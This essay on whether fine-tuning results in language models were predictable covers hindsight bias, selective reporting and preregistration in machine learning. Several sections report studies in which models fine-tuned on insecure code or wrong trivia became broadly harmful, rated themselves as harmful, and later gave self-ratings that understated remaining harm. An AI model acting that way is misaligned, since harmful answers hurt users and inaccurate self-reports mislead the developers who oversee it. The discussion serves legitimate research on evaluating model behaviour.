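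As with the function pairs, several rules fit the data. For example, a model that always picks the option with the larger number would make the same choices. If the fine-tuned model calls itself bold, it has combined many documents and produced a description that people would use. The researcher also has to check that the model doesn't call everybody bold, since fine-tuning might make words about gambling more likely in any answer.

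After the insecure-code models rated themselves as poorly aligned, the team checked whether the ratings were accurate. This is a small clue that the team thought the models might be wrong about themselves, at least on a subject so far from code. The team's later blind survey was about emergent misalignment, so it doesn't show whether people expected the self-descriptions.

### Whether latent inference made self-description predictable

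*Tell me about yourself* appeared about seven months after *Connecting the Dots*, and its experiments have the same structure. In the later paper, the hidden fact is the model's own policy, each document reveals one choice, and the model is asked to describe the policy in words. Someone who had read *Connecting the Dots* could reasonably have predicted that a model trained on risky choices would be able to say that it takes risks.

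The distinction the *Looking Inward* team made also supports this prediction. A co-author argued in the thread that out-of-context reasoning concerns facts implied by the training data, which any sufficiently capable model could infer from the same data. A taste for risk is such a fact, because a person reading the gambles would notice it too. Self-description therefore doesn't require the privileged access that the *Looking Inward* experiments were designed to detect, so their mixed results are not a strong reason to expect failure.

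But there were two reasons to expect failure. First, models did poorly on the mixture of functions, the only latent-inference task that gave them no name to connect with what they had learned. Risky choices have such a name only if the model connects them with the word "you" in a later question. Second, developers train assistants to describe themselves as careful and helpful, whereas the model had no earlier description of City 50337. Training on a few thousand gambles might not change how the model describes itself.

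The function experiment had already shown that models could go from examples to a rule, which made it the closer precedent for models describing their own behaviour. A forecaster might also have had doubts because of the reversal curse, since models in the 2023 chatbot experiment had gone the other way, from a description to behaviour. On balance, a reader of *Connecting the Dots* should probably have put the chance of at least partial success above 50%, though this is easy to say in hindsight.

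The closest thing to an advance prediction in the *Looking Inward* thread is conditional. Thane proposed testing whether a model that "dislikes violent movies" could predict, without writing the review, that its review of a slasher film would be negative. Thane argued that a model that could in some sense reflect on itself should be able to do this, but was sceptical that models had such abilities.

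In reply, a co-author distinguished noticing a current state, such as the start of a headache, from noticing a pattern in one's behaviour, such as shyness among new people. The co-author was more interested in the first, because another model with the same observations could learn the second kind of fact just as well. This seems to assume that a model could learn such patterns from data, which is roughly what *Tell me about yourself* later reported. However, the co-author didn't say whether a model would recognize the pattern as its own, which was the uncertain part.

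### Models that rate themselves as harmful

By 2026, researchers had much more reason to expect accurate self-descriptions. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether a model's self-description changes with its behaviour when training makes that behaviour worse and then better. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code.

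At each stage, the researchers measured how harmful the models were using 320 prompts designed to provoke abuse, stereotyping or dangerous advice. They collected ten answers to each prompt and counted only the worst. They also asked the models to rate themselves on traits such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. In one of the four rating methods, the model rated itself indirectly by answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait. This resembles the Situational Awareness Dataset task in which only an AI should answer in German.

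Both measures run from 0 to 1, where 1 is most harmful, and both were close to zero before fine-tuning. The averages over the three model sizes were as follows:

| Fine-tuning | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings moved in the right direction every time. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79, although the 15 were versions of only three original models.

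In the second row, after the corrective training on trivia, the models rated themselves as almost harmless, but their worst answers were still fairly harmful. Vaugrante and colleagues found that this gap came from the two smaller models. The two scales measure different things, so we can't tell how far off, if at all, the self-rating of 0.14 was. But a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

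Vaugrante and colleagues introduce the experiment by asking whether a model can report the change in its behaviour and whether its self-assessment updates after realignment. They don't give an expected answer or effect size for either question. The direction of the first result was fairly easy to predict by then, since Betley's team had already seen insecure-code models give themselves low alignment scores. The gap after realignment would have been much harder to predict.

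The models may also not have been reporting on themselves at all. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the assistant people talk to is one of many characters the underlying model can simulate, and that fine-tuning can change that character's personality. A model playing an evil character will call itself evil because that is what the character would say. Vaugrante and colleagues interpret the high correlations as a sign that behaviour, stated intentions and self-ratings reflect one underlying state and so are not independent signals.

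In that interview, Evans described two other experiments that show a model's description of itself can follow its training data and still be false. The model fine-tuned on 90 harmless facts from Hitler's biography gave its name as Adolf Hitler. The team trained another model on about 200 exchanges in which a user asks for a bird's name and the model gives one that people stopped using after the 19th century. When asked for a recent invention, this model might name the electric telegraph.

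Evans said that the team found the bird-name effect by accident while trying to understand other odd results, and that "we were surprised by this finding". The effect occurs in some models but not others, and the team was still trying to find out why.

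## How hindsight bias and selective reporting distort the record

Evans said that the bird-name effect had surprised his team, but he said this after they had found it. Most of the record has this weakness, because people described their expectations after they knew the answer. Hindsight bias should make a result that nobody foresaw look predictable. Selective reporting has the opposite effect, because researchers have more reason to write up a surprising result and to mention that it surprised them. Psychologists have studied hindsight bias for fifty years, but it is much less clear how strongly selective reporting affects research on out-of-context generalization.

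### Estimates made after learning the outcome

Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with an extra sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one, so three of these groups learned something false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been in the light of the passage. For the Gurkha war, one set of students gave these average estimates:

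| Outcome | Students who had read no outcome | Students who had read that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff used four events in six versions of the experiment, which gave 24 comparisons like these. The estimate rose in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

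The supposed outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's importance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, a reader who learns that models can't reverse facts could see the way training updates the weights as decisive and forget that ordinary text often states a fact in both orders.

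Fischhoff then tested whether people could ignore an outcome they already knew. He told 80 students what had happened and instructed them to answer as they would have without knowing. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know it. In a third experiment, students guessed how other students who had not learned the outcome had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. So the bias also affects judgements about what other people should have expected.

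In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested how well people remembered their own forecasts. Just before Richard Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, participants estimated the chance of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the visits, they tried to recall their estimates. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened and underestimated those they had given to events they thought had not. A researcher who recalls what a team expected from a project is doing much the same task, usually without an original figure to check.

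These shifts are moderate. In the 1975 experiments, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, which would turn an estimate of 10% into 18% and one of 40% into 57%. On these figures, hindsight could lead a reader who had been unsure about reversal to feel that failure had always been more likely, but it would not make failure seem obvious to someone who had thought it very unlikely.

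Attempts to repeat the experiments have also had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, repeating the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome. The average effect was 0.60 standard deviations, which puts the typical person who knew the outcome above about 73% of those who didn't. The failures, in 2024 and 2025, came from studies that also looked at symptoms of depression.

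### How surprising an experiment looks once it has a result

Paul Slovic and Fischhoff tested hindsight bias about scientific results in 1977. All participants read how some experiments worked, according to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023). One group also learned what the experiments had found, while the other considered the same findings as hypothetical results. The group that knew the findings rated them as less surprising and more likely to replicate.

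Chen and colleagues repeated this study too. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, they had 608 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. That is a moderate difference, so the two groups' ratings would overlap a great deal.

The 1977 design closely matches what happened with emergent misalignment. Respondents to the blind survey correspond to the group that didn't know the findings, and readers of the announcement correspond to the group that did. We should expect the readers to be less surprised even if both groups had held the same views beforehand. Hindsight bias alone could therefore explain why Will, one of the readers, disagreed with the surveyed researchers.

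Slovic and Fischhoff tested whether they could reduce hindsight bias by asking participants who knew an experiment's result to explain how it could have had the opposite one. This weakened the bias but did not eliminate it.

In their research review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) report that asking people to explain a different outcome is consistently effective against the bias. They suggest that a known outcome brings to mind the facts that fit it, and people tend to stop at the first good explanation. Explaining a different outcome may bring back some of the facts they passed over. In one study, physicians who had to give a reason for each of several competing diagnoses showed less hindsight bias about the correct one, though some bias remained.

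The remedy can backfire if people have to list too many reasons. Munnich and colleagues cite an experiment, also about the Gurkha war, in which participants who listed two thoughts about an alternative outcome thought it more likely, while those who listed ten thought it less likely. Participants apparently took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that the alternative was implausible. Roese and Vohs recommend listing no more than two or three reasons.

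Munnich and colleagues also ran their own preregistered experiments, with 112 online workers and then 166 psychology students. Participants read about four studies, on subjects such as television and language delay. Some were told the results, and some were given an explanation as well. The researchers expected both the results and the explanations to reduce surprise, but found little sign of either effect. Among the students, those given explanations were on average slightly more surprised than those told nothing about the results.

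The researchers suspect that having participants explain an alternative result before rating the real one removed the bias. They may be right, but every participant in these experiments did this, so the experiments can't rule out that the bias was already weak.

There were sensible reasons to expect that language models could reverse facts, and that training them on insecure code would affect only the code they write. It is therefore too strong to call the opposite results "obvious."

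### Claims of obviousness and statements of surprise

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three beliefs: "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". Each belief leads to a different kind of claim. The record contains few clear examples of people saying they had predicted a result, though Colin Fraser said so about emergent misalignment and Marcus could cite a book. Nanda's argument about lookup tables belongs with "It had to happen", because it concerns how transformers work rather than what Nanda had expected.

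According to Roese and Vohs, a surprising outcome can increase hindsight bias, but only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. This is almost exactly what happened to one reader of *Connecting the Dots*, who found the results unsurprising after working out an explanation. The reader acknowledged this order of events, but someone who found the same explanation more quickly might not have noticed being surprised.

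So even when a good explanation makes us more confident about what caused a result, we should be more careful about trusting the researcher's memory of what they expected. Hindsight bias should be weakest for results that still lack an explanation. The team behind the chatbot experiment couldn't say why paraphrases helped, and Evans's team was still trying to understand the bird-name effect in 2026. With no explanation to make these results feel natural, the researchers probably found it easier to remember being surprised.

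Statements of surprise would deserve more trust than claims of obviousness if hindsight bias were the only distortion, but people sometimes have a motive to claim surprise. Roese and Vohs note that saying "I never could have seen it coming" can be a way to avoid blame, and that people say it more when they had control over what went wrong. Bystanders are more inclined to claim that they knew it would happen. A company whose fine-tuned model began insulting its customers would have a reason to call the behaviour unforeseeable. Evans and his colleagues had much less reason to claim surprise at emergent misalignment, since nobody was going to blame them for discovering it in a test model.

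In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, the reverse of the usual effect. Yet their memories of their own expectations still shifted towards what had happened. Someone who sincerely says nobody could have seen a result coming may therefore still remember their own forecast as more accurate than it was.

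Most participants in these studies were judging events they had no part in. The best evidence on how scientists judge their own results is a survey of 351 conference poster presenters, which Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) describe in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that presenters who had preregistered their studies found their results about as expected as those who had not (the correlation was −0.01). Blank and colleagues said the finding had initially surprised them too, and concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

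The survey doesn't show that the presenters were unbiased, since both groups might have misremembered equally. Expertise isn't reliable protection against hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs cite an early meta-analysis in which experts showed less of it, and a larger, later one that found no relation. Given this bias, it seems reasonable to discount claims of obviousness in the record somewhat and to give stated surprise a little extra credit, though selective reporting probably matters more.

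### Which results people write about

Before anyone reads about a result, researchers have to notice it, pursue it, write it up and get other people interested, and surprise helps at each stage. Researchers found the reversal curse, emergent misalignment and the bird-name effect by accident, and would probably not have investigated them if the models had behaved as everyone assumed.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that AI researchers seldom publish negative results because reviewers reject such papers, writing them takes time, and few people cite them. This is a position paper, and it doesn't count how many negative results go unpublished. *The Reversal Curse* doesn't fit a simple version of the argument, because it reported a failure and became widely known.

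In this field, whether a result makes a good paper may depend less on whether the model succeeded than on whether the result contradicts what people believed. A model's failure at a task that looks trivial makes a good paper, and so does its success at one that looks impossible, but failure at a task that everyone considered too hard does not. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams praise a NeurIPS workshop that invited researchers to debunk common wisdom about deep learning. Such a workshop provides a venue for negative results, but only for those that contradict an accepted view.

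Researchers may report selectively without realizing it. They could drop an experiment with a dull result because they sincerely believe it was poorly designed. Bradon (1996), in *Outcome Bias in Judgements of the Quality of Experimental Designs*, found that knowing the outcome influenced people's opinion of an experiment's design more than any other factor. Statistical expertise didn't remove the effect. When Bradon asked participants which factors were relevant to quality, their answers were the opposite of what they had actually used.

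Suppose forecasters predict the results of 100 fine-tuning experiments and get 90 right, but researchers publish only the 10 results the forecasters got wrong. Anyone who reads the literature will find that the forecasters were wrong every time, and may conclude that nobody can predict what models learn from their training data.

Now suppose the forecasters had been right only half the time. There would be 50 papers instead of 10, and the forecasters would still be wrong in all of them. A reader who doesn't know how many experiments the researchers ran can't tell these forecasters from the ones who were right 90% of the time.

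Selection is presumably less extreme in practice. If the researchers also published 10 of the 90 results that the good forecasters had predicted correctly, the forecasters would appear to be right half the time. The same is true whenever forecasters are right 90% of the time and researchers are nine times as likely to publish an unexpected result as an expected one.

Nobody knows the ratio of surprising to expected results in out-of-context generalization. Some evidence suggests that selection within individual projects is not very strong. The *Connecting the Dots* team says it had almost no failed tasks to leave out. Researchers also publish follow-up studies with fairly predictable results, such as Vaugrante and colleagues' finding that models' self-ratings worsened when their behaviour did. But most fine-tuning is done outside research projects, by companies and hobbyists who have no reason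 to report a run that does what they want. Those runs belong in the ratio's denominator, but anyone who looks for predictions by starting with papers that emphasize a surprise will miss them.

The record is therefore poor evidence of how often researchers are wrong about fine-tuning, but it can still show that they were wrong about a particular result. One good example is enough for a developer who wants to know whether careful people can completely miss a dangerous side effect.

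### How much the word "surprising" is worth

Selective reporting affects how authors describe results as well as which results they report, because authors can call an expected result surprising. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 papers report results their authors had not expected and 100 report results they had. The authors claim surprise in 90 of the first group and 50 of the second, so 90 of the 140 papers with such a claim report an unexpected result. For a reader who knows nothing else about a paper, the claim raises the probability that its result was unexpected from 50% to about 64%.

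A claim of surprise multiplies the odds that the result was unexpected by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which would take a reader who started at 20% to only 31%. Under the same assumptions, the absence of a claim is more informative. Of the 60 papers that don't mention surprise, only 10 have an unexpected result, so for a reader who started at 50%, the probability falls to 17%.

The value of a claim of surprise as evidence depends mainly on how often authors make it about results they had expected. Hindsight bias should weaken the evidence somewhat, because some authors forget that they were surprised and so don't report it. But if authors claimed surprise at 60% of unexpected results and only 5% of expected ones, the claim would still raise the chance that a result was unexpected from 50% to 92%. If they routinely exaggerated and claimed surprise at 50% of expected results, the chance would rise only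 to 55%, making the claim nearly worthless.

Statements that say what the author had expected instead of the actual result are preferable to phrases like "to our surprise" or "a surprising failure" because they are harder to write out of habit, though authors make them less often. If authors gave a specific alternative for 40% of unexpected results and 10% of expected ones, such a statement would raise the probability that a result was unexpected from 50% to 80%. Examples include Evans's remark that he had expected GPT-4's base model to score zero on its long answers, and the statement by Betley and colleagues that they had expected their model to learn only the narrow task.

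Repeated claims of surprise about the same result add less evidence than they seem to, because they are often not independent. Two independent claims, each multiplying the odds that the result was unexpected by 1.8, would raise an even chance to 76%. But co-authors share an abstract, discuss their results for months and usually agree on how to describe them. Similarly, a later paper that cites the blind survey on emergent misalignment adds no respondents to it. The problem is worse in this field because Evans co-wrote many of the main papers and is also the source for the poll, the survey and much of what is known about his team's expectations.

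A similar selection effect may explain why we know about his informal poll. If most of his colleagues had correctly predicted the latent-inference results, he would have had little reason to mention the poll when an interviewer asked whether the results were surprising. We might never learn of other polls in which most people predicted the results correctly.

Hindsight bias is not a good explanation for what Evans remembered. In Fischhoff's experiment on other people's judgements, it made participants think that others had considered the true outcome more likely. It should therefore have led Evans to remember more colleagues saying yes, but he remembered most saying no. A wish to tell a good story could have had the opposite effect, by making a clear "no" easier to recall than a "maybe". Bradon found that learning an outcome distorted people's memory of task details, so even an honest memory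 of what Evans asked could be slightly wrong.

### Who answered, and what the question suggested

The small sample alone could make the result of Evans's poll uncertain. If he had picked ten people at random from the field and seven had said no, the share of the field who would have said no could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

Evans almost certainly didn't choose his respondents at random. In *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, he said he finds it useful to talk to people outside a project, "like others in AI safety", because they can give him new ideas. If he polled people in such conversations, they probably knew him and his earlier work. Some would have read *The Reversal Curse* the year before, which could have made them more likely to say no. Colleagues who talk to each other also tend to hold similar views, so polling ten of them may provide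 little more information than polling three or four strangers.

On the other hand, alignment researchers spend much of their time worrying about abilities that models might have but not show. Evans said in the same interview that academics are on average more sceptical about applying concepts such as self-awareness, or even knowledge, to language models. A larger share of academics might well have said no. If so, his choice of respondents makes the result look less surprising than a wider sample would have.

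Forum commenters are self-selected. Readers who think a result is obvious have a point to make, and those who are astonished may want to discuss it, but readers who would have given it a 40% chance have little to add. The threads on the reversal curse and *Looking Inward* show that some readers found the results obvious and others were astonished, but not which reaction was more common.

A question can also reveal part of its answer. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, argue that some hindsight bias comes from what participants infer from the task itself. People assume that an experimenter tells them something for a reason. They presumably assume the same about a colleague's question, and a researcher who asks whether a strange experiment would work may well have just seen it work.

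How much being asked about an experiment changes a prediction depends on how sure the person already was. Suppose a colleague thinks success is 10% likely, and believes that researchers are three times as likely to ask about an experiment that worked as about one that failed. With these invented figures, being asked would raise the colleague's estimate to 25%, and they would still say no. Someone who began at 40% would move to 67% and say yes. Being asked would have made Evans's colleagues more likely to say yes, so the fact that most said no is somewhat stronger evidence that the result was unexpected.

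But his tone could have suggested the opposite, since people may tend to answer no when asked "Do you think a model could possibly do this?" Such hints were less likely in the blind survey because its decoys hid the real results.

### Grades for the main items

The grades below assess how well each item shows what people expected, not whether they were right. Timing is good if people committed to a prediction before they knew the result. Wording is good if a reader can tell exactly what they predicted. The sample is good if it shows what a wider group thought, so a single person's view gets a poor grade however well documented it is. Independence is good if people had no stake in the result and formed their views separately.

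| Item | Timing | Wording | Sample | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To our surprise", in the 2023 chatbot paper | Poor: written afterwards | Poor: could refer to several results | Poor: eight authors as a group | Poor: their own result |
| "A surprising failure", in the reversal paper | Poor: the team already knew of the effect | Poor: no one named as surprised | Poor: the authors, if anyone | Poor: their own result |
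| Nanda's "pretty unsurprising" | Poor: three days afterwards | Fair: clear argument, no forecast | Poor: one person | Good: not an author |
| Marcus's 2001 book | Good: 22 years before | Poor: too general to settle this case | Poor: one person | Fair: a committed critic of neural networks |
| Readers who would have guessed that reversal works | Poor: after reading the result | Fair: they named the alternative | Poor: volunteers | Good: against their own interest |
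| Forecasts that reversed text or two-way models would help | Good: before the tests they knew of | Fair: no probability or threshold | Poor: a few volunteers | Fair: one co-author, and they read each other's replies |
| Evans's poll on latent inference | Fair: beforehand, on his word | Poor: question lost | Poor: number and names unknown | Fair: outside the team, but probably acquaintances |
| A team member's guesses about functions and their definitions | Good: before the test | Fair: direction only | Poor: one person | Poor: knew the data well |
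| Evans's expectation that GPT-4's base model would score zero | Poor: told afterwards | Good: an exact score | Poor: one person | Poor: his own study |
| Blind survey on emergent misalignment | Good: respondents didn't know the result | Fair: format described, list and ratings missing | Poor: number and recruitment unknown | Fair: outside respondents, but the authors wrote the list |
| Claude 3.7's 85% forecast for base models | Fair: before Evans reported the result | Fair: a probability, but no question format | Poor: an AI system, not a person | Fair: no stake, but Mowshowitz chose the question |

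## Preregistration in machine learning

A preregistration, unlike a statement of surprise, can show what researchers expected before they had a result. Researchers submit their hypotheses, design and analysis plan before the experiment to a website such as the Open Science Framework, which adds a time stamp. They can keep the plan private until they publish.

Preregistration is common in medicine and psychology. According to *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023), its modern form began in parapsychology in the 1970s, when an editor of a new journal introduced it to make experiments more rigorous. It is much rarer in natural language processing (NLP). In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) searched the field's main archive for mentions of preregistration and found four papers, only two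 of which shared a preregistration of their own.

### What a preregistration contains and prevents

Van Miltenburg and colleagues start from a short form used in psychology, on which researchers state:

- whether they have already collected any data
- their hypothesis
- the main outcome and how they will measure it
- the conditions they will compare
- the exact analyses they will run
- their rule for excluding observations
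- how many observations they will collect, or what will make them stop.

They can still change the plan later if they report the change and the reason for it.

Preregistration makes it harder to invent a hypothesis after seeing the result. Suppose a team expects a fine-tuned model to reverse facts, finds that it doesn't, and then writes a paper that presents the failure as its hypothesis. Readers would think the team had predicted the failure, unless they could check a plan dated before the experiment.

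Preregistration also limits the choice among analyses. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from social media. A model can predict with almost 100% accuracy whether a post will get at least ten reposts, because very few posts do. A model that uses the same data to predict how many reposts each post will get explains only about 35% of the variation. A team that tried both could publish the first as a success and drop the second.

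Researchers face similar choices in fine-tuning studies. Berglund and colleagues ran 24 significance tests for reverse learning. If a team ran that many independent tests and there was no real effect, it would still have about a 71% chance of getting at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. A team that wanted a positive result could report only that one.

### What it leaves out

The standard form has no question about probability. A team that registers "the model will fail to reverse facts" may be 95% sure or 55% sure, and the registration could be identical in both cases. If the model fails, the Brier score is 0.0025 for a 95% forecast and 0.20 for a 55% forecast. Some teams may even register a hypothesis they doubt because it is interesting to test. A preregistration also records only the team's own expectations, so it can't show whether other researchers in the field would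 have agreed.

Some preregistrations don't include a prediction. Hofman and colleagues propose a template with 14 questions in two phases. Before training, researchers describe the problem, the data, the measure of success and the simpler methods they will compare against. After choosing a model but before testing it, they record its settings, any changes to the plan and whether they have already looked at the test data. They never state how well they expect the model to do. The template protects the test score from later tinkering, but a completed copy doesn't show whether the score surprised the researchers. The preregistered test questions in the emergent misalignment study don't show whether its results were surprising either.

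Van Miltenburg and colleagues ask researchers who plan to examine a system's mistakes, "What kinds of errors do you expect to find?" If Evans's team had answered this before testing the insecure-code models, they would probably have listed bugs and security flaws. Readers would then have a dated record showing that the team had not listed hostility to humans.

### Trials at machine-learning conferences

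*Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?* (Henriques, Albanie and colleagues, 2019) invited papers for a small trial at a computer vision conference. Authors had to submit their text without experiments by 20 July, and then had from 10 August to 26 October to run the experiments. *The pre-registration experiment* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020) describes a full pilot that largely the same organisers later held at NeurIPS, one of the biggest machine-learning conferences.

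Authors submitted a paper without results, in which they had to argue from theory or earlier evidence that their idea was worth testing and describe the experiments they would run. Reviewers judged the argument and the design, and authors ran the experiments after acceptance. When the organisers repeated the workshop in 2021, they planned a second review to check that authors had made "a good-faith attempt" to complete what they had proposed, as they explain in *Pre-registration in a nutshell* (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, 2021). The organisers welcomed negative results.

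Psychologists call this format a registered report. It removes one cause of selective reporting, because reviewers accept the paper before anyone knows whether the result is surprising. *Results Blind Reviewing* (Beel, 2023) proposes that reviewers of research on search and recommendation systems decide without knowing the results. This has a similar benefit, but the authors may already know the results, so their hypothesis isn't necessarily a prediction.

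The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), contain 23 completed papers, one of which has language models in its title. They include seven of the eight proposals presented as talks at the workshop. The missing one is *Policy Convergence Under the Influence of Antagonistic Agents in Markov Games* (2020), on systems that learn alongside competitors, although results were planned for the same series, according to its summary. Its authors may have published them elsewhere or under another title. If they abandoned the experiment, readers at least know that it was planned, which they usually wouldn't know without preregistration.

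The organisers considered the pilot a success. In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues cite requests to repeat it as a sign of strong interest. The organisers opened the 2021 event with a summary of positive and negative results from earlier years, according to NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021). A similar summary of fine-tuning experiments would be very useful, though it would cover only the experiments that people chose to register.

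Interest in preregistration doesn't seem to have lasted. The organisers accepted ten proposals in 2021, fewer than half as many as the papers completed from the year before. In October 2025 the computer science bibliography dblp's *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* listed proceedings for 2020 and 2021 only. Søgaard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the 2019 and 2021 workshops seemed not to have led to publications or changed practice. They were too pessimistic about publications, since CVF's *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019) includes papers from the 2019 workshop, but they seem to have been right about practice.

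Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams reported in 2025 that AI venues did not require preregistration and argued that they should. There is little sign that the major conferences reward it either. The workshops rewarded it by offering publication whatever the result, but only to a few dozen teams.

The closest thing to preregistration in fine-tuning research is probably the emergent misalignment team's list of test questions. If anyone preregistered a complete fine-tuning experiment in 2025 or 2026, with a hypothesis and an analysis plan, the preregistration has attracted little attention.

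### Six students try the template

Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use their template in 90-minute sessions. The students' task was to build a model that predicts depression in teenagers from survey data. They could choose among 12 measures of depression and 24 facts about behaviour, such as hours of television.

Several of the researchers needed reminders to commit to a plan instead of listing options. One wanted to register two versions of the problem, one predicting a category and the other a number. Another registered one way of filling in missing answers and later decided a different way was better, but kept the original because it was in the plan. All but one of the researchers saw clear value in the procedure.

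The researchers then asked what the students would do if the final test score was lower than expected. Three said they would follow the plan. The other three described steps such as changing the model's settings and testing again, which would make the new score misleadingly high unless they reported every attempt. Two of these three had praised preregistration.

Six students from one department can't show how common it is to misunderstand what a preregistration commits researchers to. But the same misunderstanding could affect any preregistered fine-tuning study, even when the researchers mean well and fill in the form correctly.

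### The case against

Søgaard and colleagues present their arguments as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who favours preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart mainly objects that much language research starts from curiosity about a model, with no hypothesis to register. He mentions a 2019 study in which researchers found that a multilingual model could transfer knowledge between languages, even ones with different scripts, and did so best between languages with similar structures. He asks how they could have known in advance which patterns would matter.

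This objection is even stronger for research on out-of-context generalization. A rule that researchers may only test registered hypotheses would have hindered accidental discoveries such as the reversal curse and emergent misalignment.

Few supporters of preregistration want such a rule. Zeny replies that exploratory work needn't be registered, and that researchers whose plan fails should be free to relabel a confirmatory study as exploratory. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who say they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses in advance. Gelman and Loken still recommend following up a positive finding with a preregistered replication if researchers can collect more data. This is usually easy in fine-tuning, because a team can invent new facts and train another model at little cost.

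Socart also points out that most NLP papers reuse existing datasets, so researchers often know the data before they could register anything. Doctors can register a trial before they assign the first patient to a treatment, but language researchers have no such obvious deadline. Fine-tuning researchers arguably do have one, just before training starts, because they often write their own training data and the model they want to study doesn't exist until training ends.

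Repeated tuning is a harder problem because researchers rarely know the best settings beforehand. If they commit to one setting, the experiment might only show that they chose badly. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, suggest registering the range of settings to search or the method for choosing one. They also recommend reporting results for all reasonable settings, since a conclusion may hold for only a few of them.

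Registering the range of settings to be tried is especially useful for a negative claim. Socart says that one good result is enough to show that a method can work, but researchers would have to try everything to show that it can't. If Berglund and colleagues had registered the 32 combinations of settings they tried, readers would know that the claim of failure applied to those combinations and that the researchers had not stopped early. Readers would also have seen that the list did not include training on reversed text, which later worked.

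Quick experiments make it easier to cheat at preregistration. Socart imagines the Greek physician Hippocrates with ten wounded soldiers and two hypotheses. He examines the soldiers, sees which hypothesis fits, and registers only that one. A researcher could do the same with a quick training run, and van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that nobody can fully prevent it. Registering predictions about an unreleased model would be a partial defence.

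Preregistration causes more delay when reviewers assess the plan, as Søgaard and colleagues assume they will. Authors in the 2021 workshop waited almost five weeks between the submission deadline and the decision, whereas other researchers reported reversal experiments within days of the 2023 paper. A private, time-stamped form involves no wait, but it comes without a promise of publication. Van Miltenburg and colleagues say from experience that it adds little work. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, however, cite a survey in which researchers recommended preregistration overall but said it could increase stress and lengthen projects.

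Preregistration could also distort the record in a new way. Socart worries that it would push researchers towards safe hypotheses and that they would defend the ones they had publicly committed to. If they registered only predictions they were sure of, most would come true, and the researchers would look better at forecasting than they are. Selective reporting has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to think the two effects would cancel out.

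Søgaard and colleagues support preregistration only for confirmatory research where errors would have serious consequences, such as work on medical or legal decisions. They argue that in most language research, others can quickly correct a mistake. This is a good argument about results, since anyone who doubts the reversal curse can train a model to check it. It is much weaker for what researchers expected, because rerunning an experiment can't recover a belief they didn't write down.

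### Registering a reversal experiment after the accident

After a model failed to name the mayor of Icardsville during the chatbot study, Berglund and colleagues could have registered a plan like the one below before training on new facts. The plan is invented but follows the main experiment they later published.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Existing data | Earlier models failed to name the mayor of Icardsville. No model has trained on the new facts. |
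| Hypothesis | GPT-3-175B will almost never answer questions in the reverse of the order it was trained on. |
| Training data | 30 invented facts with the name first, 30 with the description first and 30 in both orders, each in 30 wordings |
| Settings | Try 20 combinations on the smallest GPT-3 model and keep the one with the best same-order accuracy |
| Outcome | Percentage of exact matches on new wordings, reported separately for the two one-directional groups |
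| Check on learning | A group counts only if same-order accuracy is at least 40% |
| Decision rule | Reverse accuracy below 5% in both groups supports the hypothesis, above 20% in either refutes it, and anything else is inconclusive |
| Exploratory work | Other models, real celebrities |
| Confidence | A probability from each author, entered before training |

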